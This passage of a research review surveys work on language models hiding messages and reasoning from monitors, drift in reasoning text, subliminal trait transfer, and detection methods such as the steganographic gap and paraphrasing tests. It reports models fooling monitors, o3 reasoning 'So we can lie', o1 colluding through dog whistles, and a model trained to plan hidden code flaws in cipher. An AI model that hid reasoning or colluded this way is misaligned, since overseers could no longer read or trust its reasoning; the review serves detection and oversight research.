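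Models did better with filler than with hidden reasoning. Karpov counted the problems on which a model succeeded with only one of the two methods, treating hidden reasoning as a failure if the monitor saw the model working on the problem. Across the five models, there were 211 problems on which only filler succeeded and 25 on which only hidden reasoning did. Most of that difference came from the three Claude models, especially Opus 4.6, for which the counts were 128 and 0. For the two GPT models the counts were 32 and 20, a difference that could be due to chance. Hidden reasoning may do worse because composing a believable answer leaves the model less computation for the problem.

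The models wrote this filler themselves, unlike the numbers that testers added to Astra's questions, so the result suggests that a model can improve its own thinking by writing text with nothing hidden in it. The size of the benefit is uncertain because Karpov selected problems that the models had failed when answering immediately, and they might have solved some on a second try anyway.

Karpov used only prompts and, in this experiment, only acrostics, so a model might do better with training or another way of hiding values. His problems were also more varied than the running totals and shell games. Even so, both studies found that models could hide values they had been given but mostly could not reason with values they had hidden.

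### An earlier sign of hidden reasoning

Artur Zolkowski and colleagues had reported a small positive result in *Early Signs of Steganographic Capabilities in Frontier LLMs* (2025). They found that leading models could hide messages, and also tested hidden reasoning. According to Schulz and colleagues, who later tried to repeat the work, GPT-4.5 had to track which of two directions something faced through 3 to 12 moves. It was right 72.1 per cent of the time without hiding its reasoning, and 75.6 and 75.5 per cent of the time when told to hide it with each of two methods.

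With about 1,200 questions in each condition, chance alone would produce a gap that size about one time in twenty. Schulz and colleagues' more serious objection was that the instructions for hiding also explained the problem more fully than the baseline instructions did. GPT-4.5 was no longer available, so they tested seven models of similar ability from the same period and added a baseline with the fuller explanation but no request to hide anything.

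The fuller explanation alone raised the scores of six of the seven models by 3.6 to 8.3 percentage points. Compared with this fairer baseline, one hiding method gave no model an advantage. The other still helped two models, and in a larger test their advantage was 3.7 points for GPT-5-nano and 5.3 for Qwen3-235B.

But neither model was using the code. When the researchers decoded the text, the values they recovered were no more accurate than guesses, and answers with more accurate hidden values were no more likely to be right. They also found that simply writing more before answering did not explain Qwen3-235B's improvement. They think that trying to encode each move may have made the models work through the problem step by step, even though the encoding failed. They have not tested this, and they cannot rule out that GPT-4.5 was doing something different. Still, a better score under instructions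 to hide is not enough to prove hidden reasoning. Researchers also need to test whether the model used what it hid, as a later section describes.

### Looking for the skill in how a model learns

A model that fails when prompted might be unable to reason covertly, or it might have refused or not tried. The best available tests involve training the model, but Schulz and colleagues could afford to train only small and medium-sized models and a few larger ones. They tested the leading models with prompts alone, and would like the major developers to apply the same training to their own models.

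*Detecting Steganographic Reasoning Capability via Transfer Learning Effects* (Shiromani and three co-authors, 4 December 2026) proposed testing whether a model can hide its reasoning by looking at transfer in training, which is the effect that learning one task has on another. For example, a violinist learns the viola faster than a beginner does. This evidence could be useful because it would not depend entirely on the model showing the skill when asked.

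Any test based on transfer has to distinguish hidden reasoning from similar skills. Models in the September experiments could learn messaging and encoded reasoning without learning to combine them, so quick progress on either would be poor evidence that a model could reason covertly. Qwen also failed for a long time and then suddenly succeeded, so a model's progress early in training may be a poor guide to how close it is to learning the skill.

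### Ability and inclination

In all these experiments, researchers told or trained models to hide things. The results measure whether models can hide messages and reasoning, but a model with that ability may never use it unless somebody asks. Schulz and colleagues treat their results as an upper limit on ability, because their hidden problems were far simpler than planning an escape and they gave the models a lot of help. They acknowledge that the real limit could be higher if an easier code exists that they did not think of, or if similar training worked better on a leading model.

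The coin-flip experiment by Skaf and colleagues suggested that models have more trouble hiding information when they have to discover the idea for themselves. *Can LLMs learn Steganographic Reasoning via RL?* (2025), an earlier account of part of that work, reports that the small model, Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct, sometimes learned to fool the monitor instead of finding a code. The Qwen model in the 2026 experiments learned encoded reasoning within a hundred steps when the researchers asked it to design a code. That model was more than ten times larger, but the comparison suggests that a good part of the difficulty is thinking of using a code in the first place.

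A model also has easier ways to evade a monitor. Karpov describes work by Anthropic in 2025 in which models prompted to evade a monitor, or trained against one, mostly gave plausible excuses that contained no hidden information. In another study he cites, OpenAI's o1 tended to use dog whistles when it colluded with another model.

For some tasks, a model may not need to hide reasoning in its text, because it can compute the answer silently. The models that failed Schulz's tests could work out a few values without writing anything and then hide them in the text. A model that can compute more silently could do the same with longer problems. It would only have to hide the answer, which is easier than hiding the reasoning. The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reports that a technique behind Astra's better performance also makes it reveal less of its thinking.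 Neither Schulz nor Karpov tested Astra, and their results on reasoning hidden in written text don't show how much a model like Astra could work out silently before hiding the result.

### Whether any deployed model does this

Schulz and colleagues report that, as of September 2026, nobody had observed hidden reasoning in a model in ordinary use. They give three possible explanations: training may put little pressure on models to hide their reasoning, models may have too little control over their reasoning text, or hiding reasoning may be too hard to learn. Their experiments support the third explanation. The second is now weaker, because OpenAI reported in March that models had very little control over their reasoning text, but Astra has much more.

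Two earlier searches for encoded reasoning also found none. According to Karpov, a 2023 study by Tamera Lanham and colleagues paraphrased between 20 and 100 per cent of a large model's reasoning and found no sign that it depended on the exact wording. In 2025 Fabien Roger trained Claude 3.7 Sonnet to reason in paraphrased text and detected no encoded reasoning. Karpov calls both results weak evidence, and the models tested are now old.

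Karpov cites *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (Lopez, 2025) for cases outside the laboratory in which AI systems attempted steganographic communication. Sending hidden messages is the skill that models learn most easily, and these attempts are not evidence that a model can reason covertly. But hidden messages might be useful to a model that misbehaves for any reason, and *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (AISI, 2026) notes that recent incidents, including one in AISI's own testing, show that AI systems do not always behave as their developers intend.

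The fact that nobody has found hidden reasoning is more reassuring if monitors are likely to notice it. Suppose a developer's monitor checks a million transcripts and finds no hidden content. If it catches 90 per cent of hidden content, the developer can be 95 per cent confident that there are no more than about three cases per million transcripts. If it catches only 1 per cent, as Karpov's monitor did with Opus 4.5's best acrostics, that limit rises to about 300.

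## Private vocabularies and traits passed on without intent

Polari was a slang that many gay men in Britain used when sex between men was a crime. It mixed Italian, Romani, Yiddish and rhyming slang with words spelled backwards. Actors, fairground workers, merchant seamen, prostitutes and Punch and Judy puppeteers also spoke it, and it dates from the nineteenth century or earlier.

Some Polari words look like deliberate disguises. *Eek*, meaning "face", is short for *ecaf*, which is "face" backwards. Others probably just spread as the people who used them travelled. *Bona*, meaning "good", is close to the Italian *buona*, and a showman who said it may have had nothing to hide. A policeman who overheard them would have understood neither word. People who talk mostly to each other can end up with a vocabulary that outsiders can't follow, whether or not anyone planned it, and they may then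 find it useful for privacy. Polari speakers also used it to recognize one another and to amuse themselves.

From 1965 to 1968 the BBC radio comedy *Round the Horne* brought Polari to an audience that grew to 15 million. Its characters Julian and Sandy would tell the host how bona it was to vada his dolly old eek, meaning how nice it was to see his lovely face. Once so many listeners knew a few of the words, Polari gave less protection. Its speakers also needed less protection after 1967, when Parliament partly decriminalized sex between men in England and Wales, so it is hard to say how much the programme contributed to Polari's decline.

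Polari hid what its speakers were saying, but someone who overheard it could tell that they were using a private vocabulary. The odd language in some models' reasoning text is similar in that a reader can notice it without understanding it.

### Odd words in reasoning text

The best-known examples come from OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model released in 2025. A commenter on *The Unintelligibility Is Ours*, a post on the LessWrong forum, quoted o3 writing "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions". GPT-5 produced similar passages. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Sullivan and Koller, 2026) reproduces one from an evaluation by the research group METR, in which "Ear illusions" appears in the middle of a plan for writing code.

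One of these words, "overshadow", appeared in o3's reasoning up to 60,000 times as often as in ordinary web text, according to figures cited in the LessWrong discussion. Foreign scripts also appear. *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes a finding by Apollo Research that 0.55 per cent of GPT-5.3-Codex's reasoning tokens were in non-Latin script, about 34 times the 0.016 per cent for GPT-5. Many of the foreign words made sense in their English sentences, but they were more frequent when the model was stuck repeating itself.

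Other words look normal but have changed their meaning. In OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), Schoen and Nitishinskaya examined o3 during a stage of reinforcement learning before any safety training. As training went on, the model used "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" more often, and increasingly to mean whatever might be checking or scoring its work from outside the scenario it had been given. It also wrote "Redwood", the name of an AI safety organization, up to 0.35 times per thousand tokens, often in connection with deception or testing in general.

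Gibberish is easy to notice, but Schoen and Nitishinskaya had to read a lot of reasoning by hand to find the words with shifted meanings. A monitor that searched for "evaluation" would miss a sentence about watchers, and one that relied on the ordinary meanings of words might treat the watchers as characters in the scenario.

### Shorthand or concealment

One possible explanation is that models are developing a shorthand because it helps them reason in fewer tokens. DeepSeek V3.2 looked likely to do this because its developers penalized long reasoning. *The Unintelligibility Is Ours* tested it on puzzles about the order of events, which were named after animals. As the reasoning went on, the model dropped verbs and spaces and shortened "Dog" to "Dg".

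The abbreviations did not save any tokens. "Dog" is one token and "Dg" is two, and one passage took 92 tokens in this shorthand but 89 with the words written out in full. The model also wrote a Chinese phrase for "also don't know" with the wrong last character, one that sounds the same as the right one. People make this mistake when they type Chinese by sound, but a language model does not type. The model was most likely imitating people's hurried notes from its training data.

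Shorthand that saves no tokens could still help a model in some other way. Sullivan and Koller cite a 2025 study by Arun Jose in which models performed considerably worse when the illegible parts of their reasoning were removed. They also note that when DeepSeek penalized an earlier model for mixing languages, its reasoning became easier to read but its performance fell.

But a passage can be useful without meaning anything. Meaningless filler raised Astra's scores in mathematics, and *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) treats such improvements as evidence of reasoning that leaves no trace in the text. If odd words work like this filler, removing them could make a model less accurate even though they meant nothing. Replacing them with meaningless filler would be a better test than deleting them. If the model stayed as accurate, the particular words probably didn't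 matter.

One user put words such as "disclaim" and "marinade" into a prompt, and o3 ignored them. When the user put in other random words instead, o3 remarked on the nonsense. This informal observation suggests that words like "disclaim" and "marinade" had become close to meaningless for o3, like "um" in speech.

There is little evidence that o3 used its odd words to conceal anything. The LessWrong discussion cites results in which the words were more common when o3 answered difficult science questions than in tests for scheming. If o3 had been using them to hide its plans, they should have been more common in the scheming tests. In Schoen and Nitishinskaya's study, when o3 wrote about being watched, it often did so openly. In one test it reasoned that nobody could check its answers, wrote "So we can lie", and then raised the possibility of a hidden evaluation.

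Anwar and colleagues say it is unclear whether o3's odd words are harmless or an attempt at encoded reasoning. Their comparison between readers who know a code and readers who don't could help settle this. A developer could give o3's reasoning to another model of similar ability and see whether it can use the text as well as o3 does. A large difference would show that the words had a private meaning, but not that o3 meant to hide it, since a shopping list written in Polari would produce a difference too, even if the writer had nothing to hide. The developer could test for concealment by varying whether the model believes somebody is reading, and checking whether the odd words become more frequent around things it has reason to hide.

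### Drift as a by-product of training

The remaining explanation is drift, which Korbak and colleagues warned of. Training that rewards only the final answer does nothing to keep the reasoning readable. Sullivan and Koller compare this with supervised training, which penalizes a model for departing from the examples, including their worked reasoning.

They define a model's language drift as

LD(π) = E[ D( P(· | x) ‖ π(· | x) ) ]

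where P(· | x) is the distribution of reasoning and answers that people would give to a prompt x, and π(· | x) is the model's. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows without limit as the model gives less and less probability to things people would write. E is the average over prompts. Sullivan and Koller prove that supervised training puts a finite ceiling on this quantity while reward for correct answers puts none. They are careful to say that this makes drift possible but doesn't cause it.

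Sullivan and Koller also prove that any limit on drift lowers the highest reward a model could reach, and conclude that readable reasoning may reduce performance. The proof is weaker support for this than it seems, because their measure of drift includes the answers as well as the reasoning. People sometimes give wrong answers, and a model that reasoned exactly as people do but always answered correctly would give those wrong answers zero probability. Its drift would therefore be infinite, even though anybody could read its reasoning. Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that the drift in this proof can come entirely from the answers. They reply that on problems too hard for people, human-like reasoning followed by a correct answer would mean that the words had changed their meaning. This doesn't follow for easier problems.

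Their experiments are more informative. The researchers trained three small models on school mathematics problems, training each five times with rewards and five times with supervision. To measure legibility, they cut the reasoning off at various points and asked three other models to guess the answer from the fragment, without seeing the question. The reward-trained versions scored lower on a summary measure of legibility than the supervised ones, by 0.24 for Llama and 0.17 for Gemma. The differences remained when the researchers compared versions with similar accuracy, so they aren't only due to the reward-trained models being worse at mathematics.

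For Qwen there was almost no difference. Before training, it could already answer about 61 per cent of the problems, but it often went on to write new ones, so a large part of what it had to learn was to stop after answering. Llama and Gemma had to learn how to solve the problems. Sullivan and Koller conclude that drift comes from learning to do something new, which is also when developers most need training by reward. Their conclusion rests on one dataset and on a single model that didn't drift, and none of the text became as strange as o3's.

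For both Llama and Gemma, reward-trained runs of the same model were also worse at interpreting one another's reasoning than supervised runs were. Each run had apparently drifted in its own direction. Unlike Polari speakers, who had to keep their slang intelligible to each other, these models did not communicate with anyone else. A monitor trained on the same problems as the model it watches may therefore have no special ability to understand its reasoning.

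Commenters on the LessWrong post disagree about how common drift is in large models. One, who had worked on the o3 research, said that the repetitive strings came mostly from later safety training, but that words had already changed meaning during training by reward. Another pointed out that many other developers' models, including some more capable than o3, write far more readable reasoning. The first replied that those developers may have trained the reasoning to be readable. The second objected that if unseen training can explain every readable model, no observation could count against the claim that drift is normal. Developers could settle much of this disagreement by publishing samples of reasoning from each stage of training.

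The best explanation for most of o3's odd language, on current evidence, is that it is a by-product of training, though some of the words may have become useful to the model later.

### A preference for owls in lists of numbers

Odd words at least show a monitor where to look. In 2025 Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues described an effect they called subliminal learning, which leaves no such sign. A model with some trait writes data unrelated to that trait, and a second model trained on the data acquires the trait. *Nature* published their paper in 2026 as *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*.

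In the simplest experiment, the researchers instruct a model, called the teacher, to love owls, then give it short lists of numbers to continue. A filter discards every reply that contains anything except correctly formatted numbers. The researchers train a fresh copy of the original model, called the student, on the remaining replies without showing it the instruction about owls. They then ask the student about its favourite animal in many different ways. To check that training on numbers doesn't itself change the answers, they train a control student in the same way on numbers from a model that had no instruction.

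*Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the original filter removed between 23 and 38 per cent of the number data, and that each student trained on 10,000 of the remaining examples. Cloud and his colleagues also found the effect when the training data was computer code or written reasoning instead of numbers, and when the trait was misaligned behaviour instead of a favourite animal.

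van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the animal experiment successfully and then tried politicians. After training on numbers from a Qwen model that had been told to admire Donald Trump, a Qwen student named him in about 78 per cent of its answers. The control student named him in about 0.06 per cent. Most effects were much smaller, and students trained on numbers from teachers that loved elephants, dogs or tigers became less likely to name those animals.

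The researchers also trained a simple classifier to distinguish numbers written by a teacher model with a preference for pandas from ordinary ones. It scored 0.53, where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. A more sophisticated classifier might have found a difference, but a person reading the numbers could not have told them apart.

### Why a common starting point matters

Cloud and his colleagues proved a theorem that helps to explain the effect. Suppose that teacher and student begin with identical weights, the adjustable numbers that determine what a model does, and that a little training on owls changes the teacher's weights by Δ. The teacher's output on an unrelated task then changes by about JΔ, where the matrix J records how much each weight affects that output. In the simplest case, training the student to copy the changed output moves its weights in the direction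 JᵀJΔ. To see whether this takes it towards the teacher, we multiply the two directions together:

Δ · JᵀJΔ = ‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0

A square can't be negative, so whatever the unrelated task is, the student can move towards the teacher or sideways, but not away from it.

A model with only two weights, *a* and *b*, shows how this works. Suppose that its liking for owls is *a* + 2*b* and its number output is 3*a* + *b*. Training on owls raises the teacher's *a* by 1 and *b* by 2, so its liking for owls and its number output both rise by 5. The student is trained only to match the number output. This training changes each weight in proportion to that weight's effect on the numbers, raising *a* by 1.5 and *b* by 0.5. The student's liking for owls therefore rises by 2.5, half as much as the teacher's.

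In a student with different starting weights, the numbers might depend on *a* − 2*b*. Training it to raise that output by 5 would raise *a* by 1 and lower *b* by 2, so its liking for owls would fall by 3.

The theorem covers very small changes to the weights and gives only their direction, so it can't predict how strong a preference will be. For models that started differently, it neither guarantees transfer nor rules it out.

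### Where the effect is weak or absent

Cloud and his colleagues mostly failed to pass traits between different models, which suggested that a shared starting point was necessary. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested this in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* with Pythia, a family of small models. They compared versions that differed in their starting weights, in the order of their training data or in both. They trained two of these versions themselves, because some models released as having different starting weights actually had the same ones. The table shows how often a student's preference exceeded that of every control student, and the typical size of the increase when it did.

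| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median increase among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |

The bottom two rows are still well above chance, so transfer does not require shared starting weights. Sharing them makes a large difference in Pythia, where the median increase for the same model was about 44 times that for models that differed in both respects. In OLMo, another model family, the ratio was only about four. The strongest transfer between different Pythia models often came after training long enough to damage the student's general use of language.

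Some training methods give the student more than the teacher's finished text. In one that developers increasingly use, the student writes the text and the teacher supplies its probabilities for every possible next word. Tang and colleagues used this method to pass a preference for bears between different models in 26 of 30 pairings. But the student could learn from the probability the teacher gave to "bear" even when the word never appeared. In a related version of the method, removing animal names from the probabilities greatly reduced the transfer, so the probabilities given to those names explain a good part of the result.

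Researchers disagree about what in the numbers carries the trait. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) notes that shuffling the numbers, or paraphrasing the data when it is text, destroys the signal. But when Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's sequences with random numbers that matched only how often the teacher used each number, 40 to 92 per cent of the effect remained in Pythia and 5 to 36 per cent in OLMo. For some models the signal seems to lie largely in the teacher using certain numbers slightly more often, while for others it seems to depend more on the order of the numbers.

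In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue that the effect depends on LoRA, a training shortcut that saves computation by leaving a model's original weights unchanged and training a small add-on. They found that a preference for cats transferred best with one size of add-on and a preference for eagles with a much larger one, and that the effect disappeared when they trained all the weights. Tang and colleagues got transfer in Pythia when they trained all the weights, so LoRA can't be necessary in every model.

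The wording around a question also affects how often a trait appears. Nief and colleagues trained a Qwen student with its usual opening instruction, which tells it that it is Qwen. With one size of add-on, the student mentioned wolves in 50.4 per cent of its answers when the instruction was present and 12.9 per cent when there was no instruction. Some models seem largely immune, for reasons nobody has explained. Nief and colleagues saw no subliminal learning in Llama 3.1, and van der Weijden and colleagues found almost none in Ministral.

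### A signal without a message

Everyone in the human cases had something to say and an audience in mind, including the showman who used *bona* to mean "good". The teacher model that preferred owls was only continuing lists of numbers, and it was neither asked to influence another model nor rewarded for doing so. Its numbers also have no hidden meaning. MI9 could decode John Pryor's letters into sentences about submarines, but no key turns these lists into a statement about owls. The lists have an effect only when they change a student model's weights, so a person who copied out all 10,000 would neither learn anything about owls nor grow fonder of them.

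Human readers relied on knowledge they shared with the writer. Zhu's readers in Beijing knew who Li Peng was, and Soviet readers knew about the camps. The teacher and student models instead share mainly a common origin, in weights that connect numbers and animals in the same accidental way. A monitor could have all the information in both models and still be unable to find the trait by reading the teacher's output.

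Very little information gets through. If the teacher could have had any one of ten favourite animals, the student's new preference conveys about 3.3 bits, spread over as many as 100,000 numbers. This would be too slow for sending a password. But a tendency to behave badly could also take little information to convey, and it would affect everything the student did afterwards.

Developers often train models on text that other models have written, so a trait could pass through several generations. Vo and colleagues trained a chain of ten students, each a fresh copy of the same Qwen model trained on the previous model's filtered numbers. The first teacher mentioned owls in every answer. The rate fell to 55.6 per cent in the first student and 21.1 per cent in the tenth, while the original model never mentioned owls in 300 answers. The researchers chose two of their three chains because those teachers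 produced plenty of usable numbers, so these rates may not be typical.

A better filter would not have helped, because the numbers contained nothing objectionable to remove. Training the student on data from a different family of models would probably weaken the effect. A developer could also train a copy of the student on the suspect data and look for changes in its behaviour, but would have to know which questions to ask. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) tested 30 favourite colours and found that a student may acquire a preference for a colour related to the teacher's favourite instead, which a test for the teacher's colour alone could miss. Even the right question can fail to reveal a trait. When Vo and colleagues removed the usual opening instruction, the tenth-generation students never mentioned owls, although measurements of the models' internal states still showed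 a shift in the teacher's direction on every prompt.

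## Detecting hidden content without knowing the code

The German censors who read John Pryor's letters did not know his code, and a developer who suspects hidden content in a model's output usually will not know the code either. Statistics can help, because hiding a message tends to change how often a writer uses certain words. But a sender who is careful enough to avoid such changes leaves no trace in the text. To catch that sender, a developer has to examine something else, such as what a reader can do with the text or what the model computed while writing it.

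### Cachin's limit

The cryptographer Christian Cachin (2000), in *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography*, treated the warden's problem as a choice between two explanations. Either Alice wrote an ordinary letter, or she wrote one that carries a message. Let P_C(x) be the probability that an ordinary letter has the text x, and P_S(x) the probability that a letter with a hidden message does. Cachin measures the difference between the two kinds of letter as

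D(P_C ‖ P_S) = Σ P_C(x) log₂ (P_C(x) ÷ P_S(x))

where the sum covers every possible text. This is the relative entropy, another name for the Kullback–Leibler divergence that Sullivan and Koller used to define language drift.

Suppose that Alice normally writes "can" in 80 per cent of the places where "is able to" would do as well. If she starts using the choice to send random bits, each wording will appear half the time. The relative entropy is then

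0.8 log₂ (0.8 ÷ 0.5) + 0.2 log₂ (0.2 ÷ 0.5) ≈ 0.28 bits per choice

If the warden accused Alice whenever she wrote "can" twelve times or fewer in a letter with twenty such choices, he would wrongly accuse her over about 3 per cent of ordinary letters and miss about 13 per cent of those with a message. With forty choices and a suitable threshold, he could get both kinds of error below 2 per cent. The relative entropy gives the rate of improvement in long letters, where the chance of missing a message halves with every 3.6 extra choices if the rate of false accusations is fixed.

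Alice can avoid this by making her coded choices come out as "can" 80 per cent of the time, in the same patterns as her ordinary writing. Her coded and ordinary letters then have exactly the same probabilities, so the relative entropy is zero and no test on the text alone can do better than guessing, however long the letter is. The drawback is that she can hide less in each letter, because a choice split 80 to 20 can carry at most 0.72 bits instead of one.

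To do this perfectly, Alice would have to know the probability of everything she might ordinarily write. Cachin assumes that she and the warden both know these probabilities and that only the key is secret. He warns that the result is only as good as the description of ordinary text. If prisoners normally sent each other strings of random bits, an encrypted message would be perfectly hidden, but no warden would allow such letters. *Constructing Perfect Steganographic Systems* (2008) describes perfectly secure systems for some simple sources of text and shows that some assumption about the source is unavoidable.

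A language model calculates a probability for every token it might write, something no prisoner could do when writing a love letter. Anwar and colleagues point out that programs can use these probabilities to hide messages in text that is statistically identical to the model's normal output. Cachin's ideal is therefore becoming practical, at least for someone who controls the software that picks the tokens.

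The developer has the harder job because learning what ordinary reasoning text looks like requires examples with nothing hidden in them, and choosing those examples requires a test for hidden content, which the developer doesn't have. Examples from another model may not help, because normal reasoning varies considerably between models. This variation also limits the use of base rates.

### Comparing two readers

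People hide messages to get something done, so Anwar and colleagues propose looking at what readers can do after reading a text. The warden could show Alice's letter to Bob and to a trusted guard about as clever as Bob, then ask each which gate will be unlocked. If the letter improves Bob's answer but not the guard's, it must contain something the guard cannot see.

Anwar and colleagues call the two readers the receiver and the sentinel. The developer chooses a task with a known answer and a way of scoring it. Each reader's gain, I, is the best score it can achieve with the text minus the best it can achieve without it. The steganographic gap is the difference between the two gains, and dividing by the receiver's gain puts it on a scale with a maximum of 1:

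gap = (I_receiver − I_sentinel) ÷ I_receiver

In one experiment, a model learned to reason about coin flips using two code words for each side of the coin. Reading this reasoning raised the model's accuracy by 52 percentage points. A sentinel that knew two of the four code words gained 37 points, which gives a gap of (52 − 37) ÷ 52, or 0.29. A sentinel that knew none of them had a gap of 0.92. But in another pairing, a sentinel that also knew only two of the four had a gap of 0.70, so evidently the only way to find out how much a sentinel understands is to test it.

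As one would expect, the gap rose smoothly from 0 to 1 as Anwar and colleagues put more of a text's words into cipher, and it shrank when they gave the sentinel more time to reason, because the sentinel worked out more of the code. In a more realistic test, they trained GPT-4.1 to plan a hidden flaw in a computer program while reasoning in cipher, and the gap grew with more training. Sentinels based on GPT-4.1 had smaller gaps than those based on the newer GPT-5. The GPT-4.1 sentinels may have shared some habits with the model that wrote the text, or GPT-5's stricter safety training may have limited its performance.

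The single bit that chooses between two escape plans is very hard to detect statistically, but it can produce a large gap because it greatly changes what Bob does. A long message that doesn't help anyone with the task produces no gap, even if a statistical test would easily detect it.

A code that any capable reader can follow produces no gap either. Anwar and colleagues trained a model to summarize loan applications and then decide them from the summaries. In the training data, the applicant's nationality determined every decision. They penalized the model for mentioning nationality, so it wrote positive summaries for one nationality and negative ones for the other. About 90 per cent of its decisions were correct, compared with the 70 per cent or so that finances alone would have given. The model as it was before this training did just as well from the same summaries, so by this definition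 they were not steganographic, even though a bank would want to know that its software was discriminating.

### What a comparison can miss

The developer must be able to copy the text, give it to both readers and see its effects during the test. Reasoning text generally meets these conditions, but wartime letters did not. The FBI had no practical way to give Velvalee Dickinson's letters to her reader in Buenos Aires and score his answers.

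Choosing the right task is harder. If the warden asks about gates and the letter is about a stolen key, Bob and the guard will do equally well. Anwar and colleagues prove that for any finite list of tasks, some hidden message produces no gap on any of them. They suggest using many tasks based on the harms a developer most fears, which seems sensible but does not cover unexpected harms.

A message can also be useless until the reader learns something else. Suppose Alice and Bob agree that a hidden 1 means "east gate" if a certain lamp is lit and "west gate" if it isn't, and that a hidden 0 means the reverse. A warden who tests whether the letter helps Bob, but doesn't show him the lamp, will find that it doesn't help at all. For a model, the missing information could be a file on a company's network, or anything that reveals whether the model is being tested.

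A receiver with information about the comparison could deliberately do badly. Anwar and colleagues think this would be hard to do convincingly, because the receiver would have to match the score of a sentinel it has no information about. A positive gap can also arise because the sentinel is less capable than the receiver, so a gap that persists with several capable sentinels is better evidence of a code.

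### Altering the text

If a model relies on hidden content in its reasoning text, changing that content should change its answer. This happened when Skaf and colleagues inserted code letters into the coin-flip reasoning. As a control, they inserted the same text without a letter, which rules out the possibility that any interruption would have had the same effect.

Without such a control, a positive result can be misleading. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* tested models on multiplication after adding the same filler words or numbers to every question. The filler could not contain information about any particular problem, yet changing it changed the models' accuracy. Qwen3.5-397B got 90.6 per cent of the answers right without filler and almost none with lists of animals or colours, because it wrote long passages instead of short answers. A developer who saw a similar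 fall after swapping some of the words in real reasoning might conclude that the original words were a code.

A negative result is also ambiguous. The model may have hidden its information in a part of the text that the developer left unchanged, or repeated it elsewhere. It may use hidden content only rarely. If 2 per cent of its answers contained hidden content, a test of 100 answers would have a 13 per cent chance of including none of them. The model may also have worked out the answer internally, without needing the text.

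Negative results can also become outdated. *Investigating encoded reasoning in LLMs* reports that Lanham and colleagues' 2023 study replaced a model's reasoning with filler and again found no benefit. Several models have since begun to benefit from filler, so those tests are weak evidence about current models.

Anthropic has tested for encoded reasoning by paraphrasing whole texts. In April 2026, Anwar and colleagues wrote that no other leading developer had publicly reported tests for encoded reasoning. Anthropic collects successful reasoning from a model trained by reinforcement learning and has a second model paraphrase it. It then trains one copy of an earlier, less trained version of the first model on the original texts and another copy on the paraphrases. If both copies do equally well on new problems, the exact wording probably did not matter.

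Anwar and colleagues tested how well paraphrasing removes known signals. They trained a model to signal an applicant's nationality in six different ways when summarizing loan applications, and to decide applications from those summaries. Before paraphrasing, the model decoded all six signals perfectly. The table shows how far the model outscored a sentinel that didn't know the signal, and how many decisions the model still got right after light or heavy paraphrasing.

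| What carried the signal | Lead over the sentinel | Correct after light paraphrasing | Correct after heavy paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formatting of headings | 52 points | 100% | 61% |
| Formatting of lists | 34 points | 96% | 74% |
| A choice between two nouns | 28 points | 84% | 38% |
| Sentence structure | 27 points | 50% | 52% |
| Which risks the summary raised | 48 points | 100% | 95% |
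| How the summary interpreted the facts | 28 points | 100% | 100% |

Light paraphrasing fully removed only one of the six signals. If Anthropic's paraphraser had left a code in place, both copies could have learned it, and the test would have shown no difference between them. The result would have been the same if there had been a code but neither copy had learned it.

Heavy paraphrasing removed more but damaged the information in about 16 per cent of the summaries. In one, annual expenses of $18,742 became monthly expenses of the same amount. A model trained on such texts could do worse because the facts are wrong, and the developer might mistake the decline for evidence of a code.

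The comparison between readers detected all six signals, but it exaggerated at least one of them. The sentinel did badly on the summaries with unusual headings partly because their style was unfamiliar. When Anwar and colleagues asked it to rewrite each summary in its own style before deciding, its accuracy rose from 48 to 65 per cent. The researchers had also taught the model all six signals, and a code that developed during training might be less regular and easier to destroy.

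### Reading the model's internal states

A censor who could not break a code could have the police question the writer or search her house. Dickinson's code became much clearer once she explained it, but nobody could observe what she was thinking when she wrote about the dolls. Developers can question a model too, though its answer is just more text from the same source. They can also record the numbers it computes at every layer as it produces each token.

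The logit lens is a simple way to interpret these numbers. After the last layer, a model converts its internal numbers into a probability for each possible token. The logit lens applies this final step to the numbers from an earlier layer. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) describes the result as the token the model would predict if it had to produce one from that layer.

Fang and Marks (2025) tried this in *Unsupervised decoding of encoded reasoning using language model interpretability*. They trained a 70-billion-weight version of Llama to write its reasoning in ROT-13, a simple cipher that replaces each letter with another, and its answers in plain English. They asked it 50 questions, such as which city is the capital of the state where the first American woman in space was born. To answer that one, the model had to identify Sally Ride, then California, then Sacramento.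 It got 72 per cent of the questions right.

Fang and Marks then tried to recover the reasoning as if they didn't know the cipher. In the later-middle layers, the logit lens often gave the English word the model was about to write in code. It worked best around layer 58. At layer 40 it produced mostly fragments, with an occasional "Roosevelt" or "New York". A small language model turned the recovered words into readable paragraphs, and a larger one scored these out of ten for how closely they matched the real reasoning. Paragraphs based on layer 58 scored much higher than those based on layer 40, and dropping low-probability words improved them further.

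In the question about Ride, the method recovered her name, her birthplace and the right capital, along with the model's uncertainty about whether she came from California. The finished paragraph added her year of birth, which the model had never written, and left out the model's brief suggestion that she might have come from Texas or Florida.

Another question was about the American secretary of state in 2009, Hillary Clinton. The recovered words included "Cond", which the small model expanded to say that Condoleezza Rice had held the office under George W. Bush, though it named Clinton later in the same paragraph. The ciphered reasoning didn't mention Rice, so the model that wrote it may have briefly considered her without writing it down, or the fragment may have been noise. The method also tended to lose the last digit of a year, turning 1905 into "190". An investigator could learn from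 such a reconstruction what the model was reasoning about, but should not rely on it for names or figures.

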